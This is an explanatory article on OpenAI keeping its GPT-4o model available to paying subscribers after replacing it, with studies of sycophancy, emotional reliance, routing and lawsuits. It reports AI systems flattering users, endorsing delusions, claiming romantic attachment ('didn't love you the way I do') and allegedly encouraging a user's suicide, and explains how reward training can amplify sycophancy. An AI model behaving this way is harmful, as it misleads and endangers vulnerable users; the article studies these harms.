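# Tiered access to riskier AI models based on payment or consent

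## What is tiered access to a riskier model?

Tiered access means offering different versions of an AI model to different groups of users. It is mostly ordinary commerce, with subscribers getting a faster or more capable chatbot than free users. It raises a moral question when the restricted version is more likely to cause harm than the one everyone else gets. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did this from August 2025 to February 2026, when it kept offering its GPT-4o model to subscribers after replacing it with one it described as safer.

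### How one chatbot can run on many models

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a very large set of numbers that a company adjusts by training until the system produces useful text. Different training produces a different version, even when the product keeps its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual process. Engineers take a model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several scoring systems called reward signals rate them, and each round makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, mostly to change its personality and helpfulness, so the name "GPT-4o" referred to a series of models.

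A company can run many versions of a model at once. In ChatGPT, the models available to a user depend first on their plan. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, get GPT-5.6 Luna. Subscribers to more expensive plans get GPT-6 and can still choose the older GPT-5.6 Sol from the model picker. In workplace accounts, an administrator must enable older models before employees can see them, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

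Users don't always get the version they pick, because a router, the software that selects which model answers a message, sometimes overrides their choice. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem at more length before answering. By late October, the company was moving sensitive conversations that had begun on other models to safer ones, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

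People can also reach a model through the developer interface, or API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive its answer without going through ChatGPT. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it left the model in the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The public can therefore still use a "retired" model through other firms' products, under whatever access restrictions those firms choose.

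### Three kinds of riskier version

A riskier version is a model, or a setting of one, that is more likely to harm users or others than the default, according to its maker or good evidence. GPT-4o meets this definition because OpenAI reported in August 2025 that its successor, GPT-5, gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies. The figure compares the two models and does not measure how often GPT-4o caused harm.

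GPT-4o is an example of an older model that stays on sale after a safer one replaces it. In this kind of case, the risk is in the trained model itself and is hard to separate from qualities people like. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it wrote that subscribers had said they preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". Presumably few of them wanted the risk itself.

A mode with fewer restrictions is different, because the customer is asking for the restricted material itself. One example is OpenAI's planned version of ChatGPT for adults, which would permit erotic conversation. The company can describe fairly well in advance what such a mode will produce, but a tendency in a model's manner that may only matter after weeks of conversation is much harder to describe.

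A company can also sell one model with different safeguards for different customers. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, redirects queries on some dangerous topics to a weaker model, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and is available to a small group of approved organisations. The main worry in this case is that a skilled user could harm other people.

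### The four gates

A gate is the condition for entering a tier. Companies use payment, consent, age and vetting, alone or together, and learn something different about the person who passes each one.

When GPT-4o came back in August 2025, VentureBeat listed the individual plans that included it as Plus at $20 a month and Pro at $200. Paying $20 shows that someone is willing and able to pay, but not that they know why the company replaced the model or have thought about the reason. Payment also makes subscribers easier to trace, since they hand over a name and card details. That may deter someone who means to hurt others, but it does very little to protect a subscriber who is the one at risk.

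Ticking a box under a warning shows that a user has agreed to use the riskier model, but not that they are fit to use it. Someone in a manic episode can tick the box as easily as anyone else. Informed consent is a stricter standard. It requires that the person is capable of deciding, understands the relevant facts and is free to refuse, and a ticked box establishes none of these.

Age checks screen out children when they work. OpenAI has used age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18. But being an adult is only weak evidence that a user will be safe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reported nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. They describe delusional exchanges with people including an accountant in New York and a corporate recruiter in Toronto, who would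 both pass an age check.

Vetting means checking who the user is and why they need the version. It is the only one of the four gates that involves checking the user's purpose, and it suits a short list of security teams. How it would work for a warm and flattering chatbot is less clear, because the applicants with the strongest reason for wanting one might be those the company should worry about most.

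### Who bears the risk

All of this depends on whom the riskier version might hurt. In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, limited image generation by its chatbot Grok to paying subscribers. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that researchers had found the tool producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. According to Holyrood, the British prime minister's office replied that the company had merely turned the making of unlawful images "into a premium service". Holyrood also reported that non-subscribers could still use the feature on Grok's separate app and website. The subscriber's consent doesn't make such use acceptable, because the person in the picture never consented.

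With GPT-4o the main danger was to the user, so an appeal to adult choice has some force. But a flattering model can also affect other people, who have no say in which model the user talks to. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to a flattering model ended up about 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10% less willing to make amends, than those who talked to a model that did not flatter. These are stated intentions after one conversation, so they are weak evidence of lasting effects.

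### Sycophancy and the April 2025 update

The trait in that experiment is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when the context calls for correction or resistance, since a user who is right deserves to hear it. A model can also be sycophantic without stating a false fact. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you", which flatters the user even though it contradicts what they said.

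The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions and tried a handful on some users in A/B tests, which compare how different groups respond to different versions. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate users. Managers relied on the test results and finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April.

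Complaints began at once. A user who jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" got the reply that the idea "has potential". Another user, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations and received "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) took this second exchange from Bloomberg. On the Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation. On the Monday, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

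Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI concluded that this signal, combined with changes to memory and newer data, had weakened the primary reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check".

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In an idealised form of the training, each possible answer's probability is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time before training, and agreeing answers get one point more reward than correcting ones. Agreement then rises to about 54%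 when β is 1 and about 76% when β is 2. When β is small, whether agreement rises depends only on whether agreeing answers get more reward on average than correcting ones. If the model almost never agrees before training, there is little agreement to amplify.

So a modest bias among the people giving feedback can become a large one in the model. Cheng and colleagues found such a bias in three experiments with 2,405 participants, who rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again.

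User feedback does not fully explain sycophancy, however. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined preference data directly and found that it favored validating answers weakly and unevenly. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like, the preferred answer to a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim was 23.4 percentage points more likely to be the more validating one than the less validating one. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values across five countries, the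 gap was slightly negative.

These results seem compatible with OpenAI's account. Of the datasets, Chatbot Arena most resembles a thumbs-up button, and validating people who were in the wrong was rewarded most there. A reasonable reading is that GPT-4o already tended to flatter and the new signal made it flatter more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, so a chatbot that remembers its users may flatter them more.

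OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer account on 2 May called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release. The first statement also said that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference", and promised a choice of personalities. This is most of the case for tiers, but the April episode also counts against them, because users preferred HH in testing. Putting a well-loved model behind a paywall relies on evidence of what people like and come back for, and much the same evidence had just misled the company.

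The rollback did not remove the problem either. By Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also counted among the sycophantic ones. (*The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives the replacement as a version from November 2024. The newspaper's account rests on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and is probably the better guide.)

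### Emotional reliance, and the question

Sycophancy is a property of a model's answers, whereas emotional reliance means that a user depends on a chatbot for support or company in a way that displaces other people or harms the user's life. OpenAI looks for signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, so people who enjoy the company and keep the rest of their lives in order would not count. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. That is about 1.2 million of the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, though OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates might change materially.

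OpenAI faced this problem before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, the app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, through the API, to provide artificial companions. When Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some OpenAI employees thought it was risky to keep supplying the app, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together.

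That staff argument is close to the one over GPT-4o, but the later case is harder in one respect, because by then the maker's own measurements showed that a safer model was available. The company could not confidently predict which subscribers would be harmed, and many who wanted the older model may have used it without harm. The case raises the question of whether a company that knows a version harms some users may keep supplying it to adults who want it.

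## What happened when GPT-4o was kept for paying users?

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from 13 May 2024 to 7 August 2025. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) counts 451 days, the longest run of any default model except perhaps the original one, which it leaves out. People involved in training GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal, in a report that To Vima republished, that OpenAI's staff credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

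### Removal and return

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and made it the default for everyone with an account. During the launch broadcast, OpenAI's presenters asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Subscribers could choose between GPT-5 and a slower "Thinking" version, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). GPT-4o was no longer in the model menu.

The user backlash was the largest in the company's history, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. "I think we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout," Altman told reporters about a week after the launch. The company had assumed nearly everyone would welcome a better model and not considered how attached some people were to the old one. Altman thought only "a very small percentage" of users were in parasocial relationships, one-sided emotional bonds like those fans form with celebrities.

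By then OpenAI had reversed course. It first let subscribers recover GPT-4o by switching on a "show legacy models" setting. On 12 August it put the model back in every paying user's menu by default. VentureBeat reported that this included the individual plans, the $30-a-month Team plan, and the Enterprise and Edu plans. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed the model again.

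Three days later OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question", and reported that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. So OpenAI was already both keeping GPT-4o for people who paid and making GPT-5's manner more like GPT-4o's, presumably hoping they would stop wanting the older model.

On 26 August OpenAI named a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, as Wu notes. The company had brought GPT-4o back two weeks earlier, and it continued to sell both models.

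### The router and Altman's October statement

OpenAI's main safeguard for the restored model was the router. The plan announced on 2 September applied "regardless of which model a person first selected", so it covered people who had deliberately chosen GPT-4o. Users noticed the change in late September and objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement that Willison (2025) copied onto a personal blog. Turley wrote that OpenAI had started testing the router, which worked message by message and switched models only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

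On 3 October, OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations from GPT-4o and other non-reasoning models to an updated model, GPT-5 Instant. Subscribers who chose GPT-4o might therefore not know that GPT-5 had written some of the answers unless they asked.

In late October Altman took questions from the public in a livestream by OpenAI (2025), and so many concerned GPT-4o that he skipped some. He called it "a model that was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He said it could make things worse for people in "fragile psychiatric situations", although most adults could use it without trouble. The router was meant to let people keep GPT-4o but move them to another model when GPT-4o's behaviour was "really harmful". He described this as a measure for the period "before we have all of the age gating that we'd like". He said the company had "no plans to sunset 4o", but he would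 not promise to keep it forever.

One questioner proposed waiving the right to sue in exchange for having the router switched off. Altman refused, saying OpenAI would not do "the equivalent of selling heroin or whatever", even for a customer who had signed a waiver. He said adults who had verified their age would get "quite a lot of flexibility", but he thought the company also had a duty to protect adults who were in no state to choose what they really wanted. To act on that view, a company needs a way to identify those adults, which a subscription fee does not provide.

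### What a subscriber had to do

In August 2025, subscribers only had to pay to use GPT-4o. OpenAI mentioned no risk warning, agreement or age check when it restored the model or when it announced the model's retirement. By early 2026, subscribers also had to select GPT-4o from a submenu for each new chat, To Vima reported. This extra step was inconvenient but did not screen users.

The available evidence suggests that payment was the only condition for access to GPT-4o. OpenAI did not mention showing subscribers a notice, though one may still have appeared. Altman said in October that the age checks were unfinished. A woman who sued the company in January 2026 asked the court to order prominent warnings about the psychological risks of ChatGPT, according to Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son's favorite book to encourage his suicide*. That would be an odd request if subscribers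 were already seeing such warnings.

Requiring payment did not ensure that users paid for GPT-4o themselves or that they were adults. An employer or university usually pays for Team, Enterprise and Edu plans, so an employee or student could use the model without spending anything. Altman talked about letting adults make their own choices and said on the livestream that OpenAI had not thought the model healthy for minors, but a bank card does not prove its user's age. By the end of January 2026, the company had introduced age prediction in most markets. It presented this as groundwork for the planned adult version of ChatGPT and did not describe it as a condition for using GPT-4o.

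Altman had described the risk in public, so subscribers who followed the news could have learned about it, but they didn't have to know about it to use GPT-4o.

### The death of Austin Gordon

Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in the autumn of 2025, was one of the users who welcomed the model back. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI and Altman in Los Angeles in January 2026. Most of what the public knows about his conversations comes from her complaint, which, like most legal complaints, quotes them selectively.

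Gordon began using ChatGPT in early 2023, mainly for silly stories and private jokes, according to 404 Media's *Tell Everyone*. On Valentine's Day 2024, before GPT-4o existed, he told the chatbot he loved it, to see how it would respond. It replied, "I appreciate you too." By 2025 it answered the same declaration with "I love you too." Futurism's *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back "Inherently Dangerous" GPT-4o* (2026), citing the complaint, reports that by the end of 2024 he was calling the chatbot Juniper and it was calling him Seeker. He was also seeing a therapist and a psychiatrist.

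GPT-5 frustrated him. On 12 August, the day GPT-4o returned to the menu, he greeted "the old model" with relief and wrote that he felt he had lost something while it was away. The chatbot replied that it had "felt the break too" and called GPT-5 a version that "didn't love you the way I do". Only paying users could select GPT-4o by then, so he presumably had a paid plan.

On 28 August Gordon asked ChatGPT about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide. ChatGPT first dismissed the story as rumour. When Gordon supplied evidence, it called the case a "collapse of every safeguard". Gordon then told it that Raine's conversations echoed the way it talked to him. It replied, quite accurately, that this kind of intimacy could become "dangerously seductive or even isolating" with the wrong user at the wrong moment. It also assured him that it was aware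 of the danger.

On 8 October he began a conversation that ran to 289 pages. Gray alleges that during it ChatGPT romanticised death and encouraged him towards suicide, even though he had told it he wanted to live. Futurism, which read the whole conversation, found that ChatGPT had referred him to a suicide hotline only once. He sent his last message on 28 October, and police found his body on 2 November.

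If Gray's account is right, Gordon already knew more about the risk than a short warning would have told him. He had read about a death, recognised the pattern in his own chats, and told the chatbot he was worried. The router was also running in some form by October, so either it failed to move the most dangerous parts of the conversation to another model, or that model handled them no better.

None of this establishes that GPT-4o caused his death. He had struggled with his mental health and was dealing with the end of a long relationship. Nobody can know how he would have fared if OpenAI had stuck to its 7 August decision.

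Gray's claims against OpenAI include wrongful death, encouraging suicide, selling a defective product and failing to warn. She seeks damages and a court order requiring ChatGPT to end conversations about suicide automatically and alert a user's emergency contacts. In CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*, an OpenAI spokesperson called the death "a very tragic situation" and said the company was reviewing the filings. The spokesperson added that OpenAI, working with mental health clinicians, had continued to improve how ChatGPT recognises distress and directs people to real-world support. None of the remarks CBS News quotes is about the decision to bring GPT-4o back.

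On 3 February 2026 a judge joined Gray's suit to eleven others for joint handling, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the move. The order paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over, and it decided nothing about whether the allegations are true. (The Wall Street Journal counted 13 lawsuits. The order lists 12, because the judge had not received proof of proper notice for a thirteenth.)

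### The retirement

OpenAI had announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Many users would not have considered fifteen days ample notice.

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o mainly because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had more personality, better support for creative work, and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and because almost everyone had moved to GPT-5.2. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. OpenAI said it had brought the model back in August partly to give subscribers more time to move their creative work. It did not mention harm as a reason for the retirement.

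The Wall Street Journal's report in To Vima gives a further reason for dropping GPT-4o. OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harmful outcomes and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. The newspaper attributes this to unnamed people briefed on the decision, so it is weaker evidence than a document or a named witness.

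It is believable all the same, because it fits what Altman had said on the record three months earlier. At least one employee had been blunter. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" wrote that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon", in a post that Wu quotes and that its author later deleted. ("Aligned" means, roughly, behaving as its makers intend.)

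The two explanations are compatible, and the record supports giving weight to both. Low use made GPT-4o easier to withdraw, and its risks gave OpenAI a reason to do so. However, OpenAI (2026) confirmed in its release note of 13 February that the model remained in the API, which is harder to explain if safety was the only reason for the withdrawal.

Four days later, however, OpenAI removed the API version, chatgpt-4o-latest, which it had introduced as the same model ChatGPT used. As of August 2026, the newest fixed version of GPT-4o still available to developers dated from November 2024, before the updates of spring 2025. The version other companies can still offer therefore probably differs slightly from the one subscribers lost.

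OpenAI had tried to keep a riskier model on sale by charging for it and routing sensitive messages elsewhere. If the Journal's sources are right, company officials with far more data than any outsider concluded that the harm was still hard to contain. That would be evidence against this form of tiered access, but it is less informative about warnings, consent or vetting, which OpenAI does not seem to have tried with this model.

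### How many people is 0.1%?

The 0.1% figure makes the remaining audience sound negligible. But it is a share of all users, and free users could not choose GPT-4o at all. Among the people who could choose it, the share is

0.1% ÷ (fraction of all users with an eligible plan).

OpenAI did not publish a subscriber count with the figure, so the share of eligible users who chose GPT-4o on a given day depends on how many users are assumed to have been eligible. If one user in ten had an eligible plan, the share was 1%. If it was one in twenty, the share was 2%, and if it was one in fifty, 5%. To Vima reported that GPT-4o required a plan costing at least $20 a month. Counting all subscribers would therefore give too low a share, because it would include people on Go, the cheap plan that OpenAI had extended to 89 countries by mid-October 2025.

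The number of people is uncertain for other reasons. The Journal estimated that 0.1% "could amount to hundreds of thousands of people". In their petition to join the cases, the plaintiffs in San Francisco Superior Court cited OpenAI's figure of over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. 0.1% of that is over 700,000 people, and 0.1% of October's 800 million weekly users is 800,000.

However, OpenAI did not say whether "users" meant weekly or daily users of ChatGPT. If the daily audience were half the weekly one, the estimate would fall to about 400,000. A daily count also misses people who used GPT-4o on other days that week. If 800,000 people chose it each day and the typical person did so two days a week, about 2.8 million would have used it in a week. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that the same percentage can support estimates that differ several-fold.

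OpenAI published the figure after more than five months in which it had moved free users to GPT-5, sent sensitive messages elsewhere and made its newer models warmer, so the figure is also a poor guide to how many people would have wanted GPT-4o in August. It measures the number of users, not how long they used it, so someone who opened GPT-4o once to polish an email counts the same as someone who talked to it all night.

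### What the campaigners asked for

Users protested mainly under the hashtag #keep4o. Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 posts with that hashtag on X, dated from August 2025 to March 2026, excluding replies, reposts and quotes. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten per account, and were in 38 languages. Posting surged when OpenAI first removed the model and peaked around its final retirement.

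GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the posts using definitions that Wu had developed and tested in several rounds. It classed 57,419 posts as clear enough to analyse, and 27,560 of those made at least one explicit demand.

| Demand | Posts | Share of posts making a demand |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability: explain changes, answer users, take responsibility | 12,748 | 46.3% |
| Access: restore or keep GPT-4o | 11,613 | 42.1% |
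| An end to interventions such as routing and tighter safety settings | 5,746 | 20.8% |
| Autonomy: more control over which model one uses | 5,463 | 19.8% |

Only 5,132 posts asked for access and nothing else. Trust or emotional continuity was the most common reason for keeping the model, appearing in 36.7% of posts that gave a reason.

Wu has not finished checking how reliable the sorting is. The interim tests cover only the reasons people gave, in a sample of 200 posts that five AI models and one human coded separately. Agreement on the six main reasons was decent, ranging from 0.61 to 0.72 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Wu has not yet tested the demands in the table this way, so the four-point gap between accountability and access could easily result from how the posts were sorted. The much larger gap between those two and autonomy is more likely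 to be real.

The posts also come from committed campaigners, who numbered a few thousand when GPT-4o probably had hundreds of thousands of daily users. People who were harmed by the model, or who used it contentedly and never posted, would hardly appear in the data. Even so, it is striking that demands for accountability were more than twice as common as demands for autonomy. Wu's accountability category includes calls for OpenAI to disclose and explain major changes to its models. OpenAI could charge subscribers $20 a month for access to GPT-4o without explaining anything, whereas a gate based on informed consent would have required it to explain the risk first.

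## How much harm and good did GPT-4o do?

Neither Gordon's death nor the campaigners' loyalty settles whether GPT-4o did more harm than the model that replaced it. To show that it did, a critic needs to know how many more suicide attempts, psychotic episodes and similar crises occur in a year among 100,000 people using GPT-4o than would occur if the same people used the best available alternative. A defender needs the matching figure for benefits, counting only those the alternative would not have provided. Both also need to know how harms and benefits vary between users, because a model that slightly helps almost everyone and gravely hurts a few can look good on average.

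Nobody has published any of these figures. Most of the evidence concerns how the models reply to people in trouble, which is easier to measure than what happens to those people afterwards.

### How the models answer people in trouble

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the campaigners' complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six of the kind people have with AI companions. The invented users included a lonely retiree, someone having panic attacks and a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. Each conversation had ten user messages, fixed in advance. The researchers ran every conversation five times on each of three models: GPT-4o; o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI's intermediate generation; and GPT-5-mini, a small version of GPT-5. A language model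 scored the 2,100 replies on six qualities, using a marking guide based on clinical psychology.

| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted overall score | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The differences in empathy and in the overall score were small enough to be chance, but the other two were not. GPT-4o missed more crises but was better at avoiding harmful advice and at leaving medical questions to professionals. In the conversation about panic attacks, it scored 9.68 for advice safety, against 7.64 for GPT-5-mini.

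GPT-4o did worse at some points in a conversation than its average scores suggest. When the 17-year-old began to talk about self-harm, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, and in two of the five runs the model failed to recognise the crisis at that stage. GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8 in the same conversation. With the lonely retiree, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's hardly changed.

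This is decent evidence that GPT-4o was less reliable at noticing danger. It is weaker evidence that users were wrong about empathy, since scores near 9 leave little room for models to differ, and users may have been missing something other than empathy, such as a familiar turn of phrase. Five runs per conversation is very few. Nobody checked the automatic scores against human clinicians' judgment, and the first author founded the company that makes the scoring software. The researchers also didn't test the full GPT-5 that subscribers could choose.

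For its own comparison, OpenAI says it had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. Compared with GPT-4o, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies about psychosis and other severe symptoms, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often involving delusions or hallucinations. The experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

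These are relative reductions, and OpenAI did not publish the rates behind them. A 52% reduction could mean a fall from 40% to 19% or from 4% to 2%. The company also picked conversations that its models were likely to handle badly, so the rates in ordinary use would be lower.

OpenAI also decided what counted as undesirable. Few people would defend a reply that encourages suicide, but emotional reliance is more disputed. OpenAI now trains its models to recommend human company to users who say they prefer chatbots, and many of GPT-4o's admirers would call that a defect. The 42% figure therefore partly reflects a disagreement about how a chatbot should behave.

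The size of GPT-4o's disadvantage also depends on which version of GPT-5 it is compared with. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for two versions, graded by language models. On conversations showing signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the 15 August version gave acceptable replies 27% of the time and the 3 October version 93%. For emotional reliance, the figures were 51% and 98%. OpenAI had built the tests around cases its existing models were getting wrong, which lowers the August scores, and it gave no scores for GPT-4o. Even so, the model OpenAI offered as a replacement in August handled these conversations poorly. A subscriber who stayed with GPT-4o therefore probably gave up much more safety after 3 October than before.

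### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) provides the best independent comparison. The researchers obtained chat logs from 18 people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, for example by feeding delusions. They took 589 stretches of conversation from these logs, typically about 20 messages long. Each tested model received the conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. It then did the same for the user's next message, with the original chatbot's reply in place of its own, so its replies never changed what came later. A language model judged whether each reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings.

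GPT-4o gave delusional replies 50.3% of the time, compared with 32.3% for OpenAI's older GPT-4 Turbo and 15.6% for the later GPT-5.4. Age alone therefore does not explain GPT-4o's high rate. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, replies that claimed or encouraged a personal relationship fell from 36.0% to 11.1%, and replies that facilitated harm fell from 6.7% to under 1%.

Some competitors did worse than GPT-4o. The figure was 64.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for one version of xAI's Grok 4.20. The best alternative was much safer than GPT-4o, but disappointed users may have moved to one that wasn't.

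Moore and colleagues chose stretches in which the chatbot had already behaved badly, so these percentages don't measure behavior in ordinary conversations. GPT-4o had written most of the earlier replies, and a model may be more likely to continue in a style like its own, which would exaggerate GPT-4o's disadvantage. The test could also have made GPT-4o look too good, because it left out ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and mostly used short histories. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage a suicidal user from self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The judge's ratings matched human ratings 77.9% of the time.

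A test with single messages found a smaller gap. Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Psychotic Prompts*, gave three versions of ChatGPT statements that a person with psychosis might make, along with ordinary ones. There were 79 of each kind, according to The Washington Times (2026). The odds of an inappropriate reply were higher for psychotic statements than for ordinary ones: about 14 times as high with GPT-4o, 9 times with GPT-5 and 43 times with the free version of ChatGPT. The margins of error for GPT-4o (6 to 37) and GPT-5 (4 to 21) overlap so much that the study cannot show that GPT-5 was better.

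The two results are compatible if much of GPT-4o's extra risk built up over a conversation. Keeman and Keeman's retiree example also suggests this, since GPT-4o missed the retiree's growing dependence only towards the end. Together, the tests and the clinicians' ratings are good evidence that GPT-4o answered vulnerable people worse than the GPT-5 models of October 2025 and later. The evidence that it did worse than the August version of GPT-5 is much weaker.

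### How many users are in distress?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That comes to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These groups overlap with each other and with users who showed heightened attachment to the chatbot, so the figures cannot be added together.

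These numbers count people who show signs of distress while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause, though they are often read as a measure of damage. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some may have opened ChatGPT because they were distressed. By then most users were also talking to GPT-5, so the figures provide very little evidence about GPT-4o.

The counts are also uncertain, because false alarms can outnumber real cases when a condition is rare. If one user in 10,000 is in crisis and a detector wrongly flags one healthy user in 1,000, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real case. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and accepted some false alarms, without saying how many, to miss fewer real cases.

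The figures do show that a small change in a chatbot's behaviour can matter a great deal. If over a million people a week discuss suicidal plans with ChatGPT, even a slightly higher chance of a bad reply affects thousands of them.

### The Human Line cases

The Human Line Project, a Montreal support group, had compiled about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by early 2026. According to To Vima, the group said most of them involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 15 months. If it handled 90% of conversations in that period, it would also appear in about 90% of the crises that coincided with ChatGPT use only by chance.

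The total is also hard to interpret. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year, regardless of what software they use. Among 500 million users, that would be 100,000 people, many of whom would have talked to GPT-4o beforehand. The 300 cases could therefore all be coincidences. They could also be a small fraction of the real number, since most people who come through a breakdown never contact a support group. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases unless they know how many similar crises would have occurred without the model.

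*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 reports submitted through the research group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from users and half from their relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, most often grandiose ones, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Over half of all the reports mentioned isolation, a third mentioned a relationship breakdown and a sixth mentioned job loss. Four described a death by suicide.

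ChatGPT featured in 68% of the reports, but the form for relatives and friends asked which platform the person had used, not which model. Where people gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. That period opens with the sycophantic April update and an expansion of ChatGPT's memory, which is suggestive. It was also a time of fast growth in the number of users. The researchers could not verify any diagnosis, and before settling their differences the clinicians agreed only moderately on which reports described delusions. Morrin and colleagues present the reports as an early warning and not as evidence of prevalence or cause. (The group's founder is one of the paper's authors.)

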